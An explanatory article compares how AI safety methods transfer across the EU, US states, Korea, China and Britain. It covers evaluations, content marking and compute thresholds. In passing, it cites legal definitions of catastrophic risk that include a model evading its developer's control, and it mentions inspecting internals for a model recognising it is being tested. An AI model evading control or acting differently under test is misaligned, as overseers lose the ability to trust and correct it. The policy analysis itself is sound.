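# Sharing AI Safety Methods Across Jurisdictions

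## What it means to share an AI safety method between legal regimes

Sharing an AI safety method between jurisdictions means using a method developed in one country to make AI safer, or to check whether it is safe, in another. The method might be a test, a filter, a company procedure or a published standard. Every country has its own legal regime, meaning the laws, regulators and enforcement practice that apply to AI there. These regimes differ on which harms matter, which models the rules cover and what counts as proof, so evidence that satisfies officials in London may do little to satisfy officials in Seoul. A method is portable if it still works, and still counts as evidence, in the new country.

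The main reason to share safety methods between legal regimes is that the same few models are used nearly everywhere. A developer would rather test a model once than once per country, and most governments cannot afford to build every test themselves. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised tests would cut costs for companies working across borders, even if one country made the tests compulsory and another left them voluntary. It also recommends that tests fit local languages, cultures and norms. These two aims conflict, since every local adjustment makes a test a little less standard.

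### Kinds of safety solution

"Safety method" covers five different things. A safeguard stops a model or system from causing harm, for example by filtering out answers about growing a dangerous virus. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do, such as a set of laboratory problems with a marking scheme. A management process is a routine for people, such as having a named executive read the test results before any release. Documents record what a developer has done or promises to do. The best known is the safety framework, a developer's written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A technical standard is an agreed text from a standards body that sets out requirements or methods, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Standards are voluntary until a law refers to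 them.

Some of these methods are easier to share than others. Anyone can buy a technical standard, but following it is voluntary. Copying a filter's software takes minutes, but the copy may miss a dangerous question asked in Korean. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, government testers from ten jurisdictions agree that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. A management process needs somebody with the authority to halt a release, and a company's local office may not employ such a person.

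### Four things that can cross a border

Suppose that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, builds a test for biological misuse that measures how far a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) can help a novice make a pathogen. A Korean regulator wants to use the test. "Using the British test" is ambiguous because four separate things could pass from Britain to Korea: the method, the result of using it, a certificate based on the result, and the legal effect of the certificate.

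The method is the set of tasks, the instructions for running them and the rules for scoring. If Britain sends the method, Korean staff run the test themselves and draw their own conclusions. The two sides need to agree only on what the test is for and how to carry it out. Even that takes some work when the test covers biology, because the tasks themselves may be hazardous. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as biological datasets and ways of defeating safeguards. On that approach, Britain might send a description of the test but keep the questions, so Korean staff would know what the British had done but couldn't run the test themselves.

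Now suppose Britain runs the test and sends only the result, that the model completed 40% of the tasks. Korea's staff did not watch the test, so to interpret the result they need to know which version of the model the British tested, whether its safeguards were on, who or what graded the answers, and how much elicitation went into it. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and settings, and a tester who does too little of it can get a low score that makes the model look safer than it is. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint trial on one of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 405B, which showed that small differences in method can affect the results, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce ... Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) from NIST, the US government's standards agency. The trial covered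 general knowledge, factual errors and performance in several languages, not biology, but there is no obvious reason why a biology test would be less sensitive to such differences.

An organisation that certifies that the model's 40% score meets a requirement goes beyond measurement and judges how much risk a society should accept. British officials might tolerate 40% because they expect companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers, while Korean officials might not expect this. The two countries must therefore agree on the pass mark, the assumptions behind it, and who is competent to issue the certificate. The British institute tests models but does not license them, so the certificate would probably have to come from another organisation, perhaps an accredited testing company.

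Legal effect is what the British certificate does under Korean law. It might let the developer release the model without a second test, or it might count in the developer's favour in court. Only Korean law can confer either benefit, possibly after a mutual recognition agreement, in which regulators agree to accept each other's test reports, certificates or testing bodies. Someone would also have to decide who can withdraw a certificate that turns out to be wrong, who pays for the damage, and whether the Korean regulator may reopen the question on its own.

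Each step requires everything the previous one did, and something more. Korea has little reason to trust the certificate if it doubts the score, and it cannot judge the score without understanding the method. But agreement on one step does not guarantee agreement on the next. Two governments could use the same test for years and never accept each other's scores. A legislature could also skip the earlier steps and vote to accept foreign certificates that nobody in its own ministries understands. That would be quick, but the regulator could not detect a bad certificate.

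This is worth remembering whenever a government announces that it has "adopted" another country's test. The announcement may mean only that somebody downloaded it.

### The legal regimes in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest law. Its AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans nine practices, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out, and separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains.

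The United States has no general federal AI statute. States have passed their own laws, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) singles out California's and New York's laws on frontier models. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

Federal policy rests on executive action and is hard to define precisely. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It establishes a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before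 releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any intention to create a licence. A British biology test would have no obvious place in the scheme, since the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

Critics doubt that the programme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points out that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which made them unavailable to the public, and that OpenAI then limited a launch at the government's request. Those events look more like licensing than a voluntary programme. It is harder to tell whether the permanent arrangements work the same way, because the administration finished its testing framework in August but had still not published it by mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions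 About the Trump Administration's ... Licensing System*, 2026).

In late September the White House added a second executive order and an accord with AI companies (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A new federal task force then told developers that they must report security incidents, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The federal position as of December 2026 could therefore still change.

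Britain has no general AI statute either. It relies on its existing regulators and on the AI Security Institute, whose early access to models depends on the developers' cooperation. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). For a few weeks, the institute still had its methods and staff but risked having no new American models to test before release.

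Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets goals and carries no penalties, so ministries work mainly through guidance. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on providers of high-impact, generative and very large AI systems, although the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Singapore has no general AI statute and relies on voluntary frameworks and testing tools, alongside its sector regulators' rules. China regulates particular kinds of AI service. A company offering generative AI to the Chinese public must generally pass a security assessment and file its model with the authorities. The assessment covers political content as well as hazards a British tester would recognise.

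In the invented case, the test comes from Britain, which has no AI law that would require anyone to issue a certificate. Korea, however, has a statute that could one day give a certificate legal effect.

Some research has examined how to connect such regimes. The United Nations University's *New Policy Report on Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* compares China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and attributes slow progress to fragmented regulation, weak global coordination and too little involvement of poorer countries. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, sponsored the study. It covers self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows, so it is only loosely relevant to frontier models.

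### Who does the sharing

National institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models and study how to test them, do much of the technical work. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions that now have one or something similar. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. South Korea and Singapore recently finished joint tests of whether AI agents leak data. LawAI (2026) reports that Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own institute.

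Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, turn methods into agreed texts. The work is slow, and NIST has started a project to speed it up with early "zero drafts". Developers own the models and usually hold the most detailed test results. Several of the largest also publish safety guidance together through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Regulators apply the law and decide in practice whether to accept foreign evidence.

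AI safety institutes can share methods fairly freely, but most cannot require anyone to act on their findings. The European Union is an exception because the Commission both belongs to the institutes' international network and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### From the OECD principles to the Network

International agreement began with general principles. In 2019 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles under which AI should be robust, secure and safe. Hardly anyone could object to these principles, but they were too general to base a test on.

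The institutes came out of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain and the United States both announced theirs around that meeting, according to TIME. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) treats that statement as the network's founding document. Germany and Italy signed it and looked like possible members, but Kenya took the last of the initial places. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* notes that China attended the Bletchley summit but was not part of the network.

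The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists four priorities: research, common testing practices, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Many of its promises include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members gave up very little freedom by signing. Some outsiders wanted more, and in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) urged the members to work towards consensus on safety practices and suggested starting with developers'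 safety frameworks.

The group narrowed its focus at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members and Britain as its new coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of mandate as well as name, towards rigorous and comparable ways of evaluating AI. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes' names had earlier that year.

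The Network completed its first best-practice guidance around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers how to choose a test's objectives, make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and keep proper logs. It concerns methods and results, while each government still decides on certificates and their legal effect.

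## Checking whether a safety technique depends on local law, language or institutions

A regulator who wants to borrow a foreign safety technique needs to know which parts of it work only in its country of origin. There is no agreed way to find out. The six questions below are a working synthesis, and a regulator with other concerns could reasonably add to them.

1. Does the pass mark rest on a harm that local law defines? Every government regards a man-made epidemic as a disaster, but governments disagree about what counts as extremism, obscenity or an insult to the state.
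2. Does the technique depend on language or culture? A slur in one country can be a harmless word in another.
3. Does it need data or findings that may not travel? Privacy law, trade secrets and security classification can each stop a file at the border.
4. Does it need access to a model that only some parties have? Anyone can type questions into a public chatbot. Far fewer people can get at its weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour.
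5. Can a second team repeat it? If nobody else can, the receiving regulator has to take the sender's word for the result.
6. Does the receiving country have a body able to act on the result? A worrying test score does little good in a ministry that has no power over the developer and no expert who can interpret the number.

These questions help determine whether a technique would work in another jurisdiction, but not whether its owner would be willing to share it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that some safety techniques also make models perform better. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. A government might keep such a technique to itself even if it would work just as well elsewhere.

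### Seven techniques

A developer trains a model to refuse by showing it many requests that it should decline and adjusting the weights until it declines those and similar ones. The choice of examples reflects someone's view of harm. Every country would include requests for instructions for making nerve gas, but only a few would include requests for a rude joke about the head of state. Refusals learned from English examples may also carry over imperfectly to other languages. Only someone who holds the weights can retrain the model, but anyone with an account can test it by sending the same requests again.

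A content filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads the user's request or the main model's answer and blocks anything in a forbidden category. It has the same legal and linguistic problems as trained refusals. But it is much easier to adapt because it sits outside the main model, so a company can run a different filter in each country. A firm in Seoul could build the Korean filter without access to the main model's weights.

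Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the hypothetical British biology test, measure an ability that is the same in every country, although the acceptable score might differ. Secrecy and access are harder problems. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons capabilities involve information relevant to national security, which a partner could learn by cooperating. Testers may also want a version of the model without its safeguards, and developers give very few people access to that version.

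Protecting a model's weights from theft involves encryption, limits on which staff can copy files, and alarms for unusually large transfers. A thief with the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without a filter. Protecting weights doesn't depend on language, and it depends little on law except where background checks on staff conflict with employment or privacy rules. But no company will publish a full description of its defences, and an outside team can repeat a practice break-in only if the company lets it.

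A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author divides that overall claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Nuclear power and offshore oil companies wrote safety cases long before AI companies did. The template is easy to reuse in other jurisdictions, but the finished argument is not, because "safe enough" is partly a legal standard and some of the smaller claims are about local conditions. For example, an argument that assumes the police will act on a misuse report within a day is weaker where they take longer.

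Researchers can also inspect a model's internals by recording the activity inside the network while it runs and looking for patterns that correspond to something of interest, such as recognising that a conversation is a test. The mathematics is the same in every country. However, the analysis requires the model's weights, so outsiders can repeat it on a model that anyone may download but not on a closed one. It is also unclear how most regulators would use the result, since AI laws generally set requirements for conduct and documents, not for network activity.

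Marking pictures, recordings or text as AI-generated scores in the middle on almost every question. The answers in the table are for typical cases, so a particular filter or test could well score differently.

| Technique | Harm defined by local law? | Depends on language or culture? | Data that may not travel? | Restricted access to the model? | Can a second team repeat it? | Who must be able to act |
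|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes, apart from the gravest harms | Yes | Some hazardous examples | To change them, not to test them | Yes | The developer |
| Content filters | Yes, apart from the gravest harms | Yes | Some hazardous examples | No | Yes | Whoever runs the service |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | In the pass mark only | Slightly | Yes | Often | Only with the same tasks and settings | A body with security-cleared experts and influence over releases |
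| Marking of AI-generated content | In deciding what needs a mark | For visible labels and for text | Some logs and detection secrets | To add a watermark during generation | Yes for metadata, partly for watermarks | A regulator of providers and platforms |
| Protection of model weights | No | No | Yes, details of the defences | Yes | Only with the owner's permission | The developer, and a body able to inspect it |
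| Safety cases | Yes | Through the evidence | Yes, company evidence | To check the evidence | The reasoning, but not always the evidence | A reviewer with power to reject the case |
| Inspection of internals | No | Slightly | Rarely | Yes | Only if the weights are available | Experts who can interpret the findings |

Every technique has some problem when transferred between jurisdictions. Weight protection and the inspection of internals depend least on law and language but most on having a model, which is awkward for a country without a frontier developer. Such a country can copy a filter immediately, though it must rewrite the categories. It could use a published method for inspecting internals without changes, but only if it had a model to inspect.

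### Content marking in China, the European Union and California

This section covers marking in full because these three regimes now regulate it in some detail. Engineers can choose from three layers. Metadata is descriptive information stored in a file, like the date and camera model in a photo. A watermark here means a pattern in the picture, sound or wording itself that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. A visible label is a notice, an icon or a spoken warning.

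China's rules on labeling AI-generated content have applied since 1 September 2025. According to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an unofficial English translation, providers of certain listed services must add labels that people can see or hear, for example on a picture, at the start of a video or beside a text. The label must stay on any file a user downloads. Providers must also add metadata that describes the content and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry, lists the accompanying standard, GB 45438-2025, as mandatory. According to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), the standard specifies the form of the visible labels and the metadata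 to add.

Under the Chinese rules, platforms do much of the labelling work. A platform must check each file's metadata and put its own notice around the post. The notice must say that the content is synthetic if the metadata identifies it as such, that it may be synthetic if only the uploader has declared it, and that it is suspected to be synthetic if the platform has merely found traces of generation. A user may ask a provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider must then make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

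In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, but it doesn't specify a technique. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, who are independent experts, specified techniques in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). They found that in most cases no single technique meets the Act's four criteria of effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability, so companies that sign the code must normally use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. Signatories must also offer a detection tool, free in nearly all cases. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try every company's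 tool.

Visible labels are optional for providers under the code because Article 50 instead requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system professionally, to label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes that satire and art can carry a less intrusive disclosure. AI-written text is exempt from labelling if a human reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

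Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance because the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. Everyone else must persuade national authorities that their own measures are sufficient. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the provider section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent. The marking duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

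California's AI transparency law took effect in August 2026 and the legislature rewrote it within weeks, so many summaries of it are already wrong. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the amending act, SB 1000, which applied from 30 September. The law used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users, but it now covers any generative system publicly accessible in the state, with a few exemptions. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or only altered the content. It must also be extremely hard to remove and work with widely recognised industry standards. Providers must supply a free tool for reading the disclosure or point users to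 someone else's.

SB 1000 also removed the requirement that providers offer users a visible label. The bill's author argued that visible labels lead people to assume that unlabeled content is authentic, according to a June analysis of a draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is the quickest way for a consumer to learn where something came from. Both points seem right, and China and California have given them different weight.

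| Layer | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Required, as a national standard prescribes | Required by the code, with a digital signature, except for plain text | Can carry the required disclosure, in a widely recognised format |
| Watermark | Encouraged | Required by the code, except for very short text | Not required by name, but helps the disclosure survive |
| Visible label | Required for listed services | Deployers must label deepfakes and some text; optional for providers | Not required |

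Metadata is the layer that serves all three regimes, at least for images, video and audio. The European and Californian requirements fit together especially well. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that C2PA, an open specification for attaching a signed history to a file, is the only existing technology that meets the European code's criteria for signed metadata. C2PA is also an obvious candidate for California's "widely recognised" standard. The similarity is partly deliberate. In a press release from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the European drafting group call the Californian law instrumental in shaping their rules. Becker wrote the law, so his office had an interest in publishing this praise, but a comparison of the two texts supports it.

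China's standard is harder to accommodate because it prescribes its own metadata, so a developer should expect to write two records into each file and to check that neither damages the other. Chinese platforms must also add their own details to the metadata of synthetic posts, which could invalidate the developer's earlier signature. Platforms in one jurisdiction may not look for the other's marks. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires large platforms to detect and display provenance data from January 2027 and prohibits them from knowingly removing it, but only if the data follows widely adopted specifications. A picture with only the Chinese record might therefore reach Californian users with no sign of its origin.

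Metadata is also easy to remove. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that C2PA acknowledges this in its own explainer and recommends adding a watermark or similar link that lets a detector find a copy of the record stored elsewhere. A watermark is therefore the natural second layer. The European code requires it, the Chinese rules encourage it, and in California it helps meet the requirement for a disclosure that is hard to remove. But the Californian committee's analysis warns that a screenshot or ordinary editing software can remove a watermark. A forger can also run a genuine photograph through an AI system that only adds a watermark, then claim that the photograph is fake.

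The visible label does not suit all three jurisdictions. A company that sells one image generator in Shanghai, Munich and San Diego could put metadata and a watermark into every picture and make the visible label a setting that is on by default in China, available to business customers in Germany and off in California. It could not do the same for a paragraph copied out of a chatbot, because California's law does not cover text, the European code relies on a watermark, and China's rules call for a visible notice.

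The three regimes also differ on some of the remaining checklist questions. China's six-month logs are hard to reconcile with the European code, which makes logging optional and requires that users control what a company records and for how long. Watermark tests are hard to repeat because no recognised benchmarks exist yet, and the European code lets companies rely on internal ones for now. All three regimes have authorities that can enforce them. California's attorney general and local prosecutors can seek $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and China can call on its internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities. A country without such an authority would still receive many marked files, because the marks travel with the content, but it could not make platforms display the marks.

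### Is technical safety the same everywhere?

Engineers sometimes argue that technical safety methods work the same way in every country, and the table gives some support for this. Encryption protects a model's weights equally well in London and Seoul, and a stolen model is equally dangerous in both. The best precedent comes from nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised detonation. The two countries were enemies with different laws and languages. The transfer was possible because both wanted to avoid an accidental war and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Given this precedent, it is hard to argue that an AI safeguard can never be transferred between Britain and Korea.

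But the nuclear lock's pass mark was unusually easy to set because both governments agreed on exactly what the lock should prevent. Governments have no such agreement about content filters beyond the gravest harms. Even for content marking, where the engineering overlaps a great deal, the three regimes disagree about whether the viewer should see a label. Many safety mechanisms don't depend on local law, language or institutions, but most pass marks do, as do some mechanisms that work through language, such as filters and trained refusals.

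The opposite claim is that safety is always a local legal judgement. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Western frameworks, which emphasise individual rights, with Chinese rules, which emphasise national security and the government's values. If two countries want to protect different things, measurement cannot settle which is right. On SB 1000, for example, the advocacy group Disability Rights California pointed out that some people who cannot speak use AI voices, and that marking those voices as synthetic would misdescribe the speakers' own words and might reveal their disability. The bill's author worried that bad actors would exploit an outright exemption. The legislature settled on exempting assistive technology until 2029, after which the hidden disclosure must identify such systems. A watermark's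 error rate could not have settled the matter, because it required weighing one group's privacy against everyone else's protection from fraud, and in a democracy that job belongs to people whom voters can remove.

This argument is strong for pass marks, but "always" goes too far, because no legislature can decide whether a watermark survives cropping or whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a virus. A country that treated such facts as matters of local judgement would needlessly pay to measure them again, and its officials would have an excuse to ignore foreign results they disliked. Faveri and colleagues do not use their own contrast to argue for this. They want countries to keep their own priorities while making their rules and systems work together, much as shipping standards allow goods to move between countries with different rules of the road. The United Nations University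 likewise makes separate recommendations for ethical, regulatory and technical interoperability. This separation is useful because governments that will never agree on what a file may contain can still agree on its format.

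## Working out which laws apply to one model and what one safety framework must contain

A developer that wants to use one set of safety documents in several countries must first find out which laws cover which of its models. Coverage can depend on the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, the model's capabilities or what people use it for. The European Union, three American states and South Korea combine these criteria differently, so two models from one company can fall under different sets of laws.

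### Who the laws cover

Most of these laws start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. The thresholds are written as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵ (a one followed by 25 zeros) and 10²⁶ (ten times as much). *EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) explains that compute is a rough proxy for capability, based on the assumption that the models needing the most compute are the most likely to be dangerous. Compute is useful mainly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but a new, efficiently trained model can outperform an older one that used far more.

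The European test is ultimately about a model's capabilities, and the developer's revenue is irrelevant. Article 51 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for example because of its benchmark results or number of users.

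California's SB 53 bases a developer's duties on training compute and revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, a "frontier model" is one trained on broad data for general use with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework. A smaller developer of a frontier model has lighter duties. It must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

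New York's RAISE Act originally had a different test, which also required a model's computing to cost more than $100 million. The final version adopted California's definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois then used the same two figures in SB 315. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the three states' thresholds "materially identical" in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

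South Korea's AI Basic Act has two separate tracks. The safety track, Article 32, applies only to systems that meet three conditions, according to BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The system must be trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced AI technology, and pose a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. BSA, a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complains that the ministry has not made clear whether the duties apply to a model or to each product built on it.

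The other Korean track depends on how a system is used, regardless of its compute. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025) explains that "high-impact AI" covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights in listed sectors such as energy, healthcare and education. One system can fall under both tracks, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out. The EU also has two tracks, one for uses such as recruitment and one, with its own compute threshold, for general-purpose models. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* is therefore only half right in contrasting Korea's technical thresholds with a European focus on particular applications.

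| Test | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea, Article 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption | More than 10²⁶ operations | At least 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue | No test | More than $500 million triggers the framework duty | No test |
| Capability | The underlying test | No test | Most advanced AI technology |
| Use | Separate rules for high-risk systems | No test | Separate rules for high-impact AI |
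| Harm in view | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk | Widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights |
| Figures for harm | None | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | None |

Any such table needs a date because the definitions and thresholds can change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions. A Korean working group is reviewing the AI Basic Act, and BSA expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable test. The European Commission can change its own threshold without a new Act.

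### What counts as the harm

The American state laws define harm most precisely. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's definition as virtually identical to those in the other two state laws.

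These figures are less precise than they look because a developer must apply them to a forecast, and nobody can calculate in advance whether a model would contribute to 45 deaths or 55. In practice, they mean a company should concentrate on disasters and leave smaller harms to other laws.

The list of three behaviours probably matters more. If a criminal gang uses a model to attack a hospital's network and directs it at every step, the attack may fall outside the state definition because people supervised it, however many patients die. The three laws also exclude harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

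The EU's definition is much broader. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a "systemic risk" comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document developers can use to show they comply, makes the definition easier to apply by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The gang's attack on the hospital would fit under cyber offence. A mass persuasion campaign would fit under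 manipulation but has no obvious place in the state laws.

South Korea's draft definition of risk also includes fundamental rights and gives no figures. According to BSA, the ministry's draft notice of August 2026 defines risk as the likelihood that someone's life, body or fundamental rights "will be infringed", together with the severity of the harm. BSA objects that the Korean constitution's fundamental rights include privacy, equality and freedom of occupation, so companies could not tell which failures were serious enough to report. BSA has an interest in narrow duties, but its objection is fair, because a biased hiring tool could infringe a fundamental right without injuring anyone.

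The hypothetical British test of how much a model helps novices make pathogens would be useful under all of these definitions, but the pass mark would differ. The European code covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, while the state laws refer to expert-level assistance. A model that turned a beginner into a mediocre technician might therefore concern the European Commission before it met the Californian definition.

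### Two models from one developer

Suppose a developer and its affiliates had a combined $600 million in revenue last year. The developer trained Model A with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and Model B with 2 × 10²⁶, and it offers both in all five places.

| Law | Model A (3 × 10²⁵) | Model B (2 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered, at 3 times the line | Covered, at 20 times the line |
| California SB 53 | Not covered, at 30% of the line | Covered, with the full framework duty |
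| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Not covered | Covered, with the full framework duty |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Not covered | Covered, but the framework duty starts on 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea, Article 32 | Not covered | Meets the compute condition; the other two conditions decide |

The developer therefore needs a European framework for both models and an American one for Model B only. Whether the Korean requirements apply to Model B is a matter of judgement. When the Korean government was preparing its decree, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad met the 10²⁶ threshold, though the government expected that some would. A model at twice that threshold might count as "most advanced" one year but not the next.

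Small changes to the example can change which duties apply. If revenue fell to $450 million, the developer would no longer need a framework in the three states, but it would keep the lighter duties for Model B. Nothing would change in the EU. A model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations would meet the Korean compute condition but not the American one, because Korea requires "at least" that amount and the states require "more than" it.

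Later training also counts. Model A would need more than 7 × 10²⁵ further operations to become a frontier model in California, over twice the number used in its original training run, so ordinary fine-tuning would not be enough. A model that started at 9 × 10²⁵ operations could exceed the threshold quite easily.

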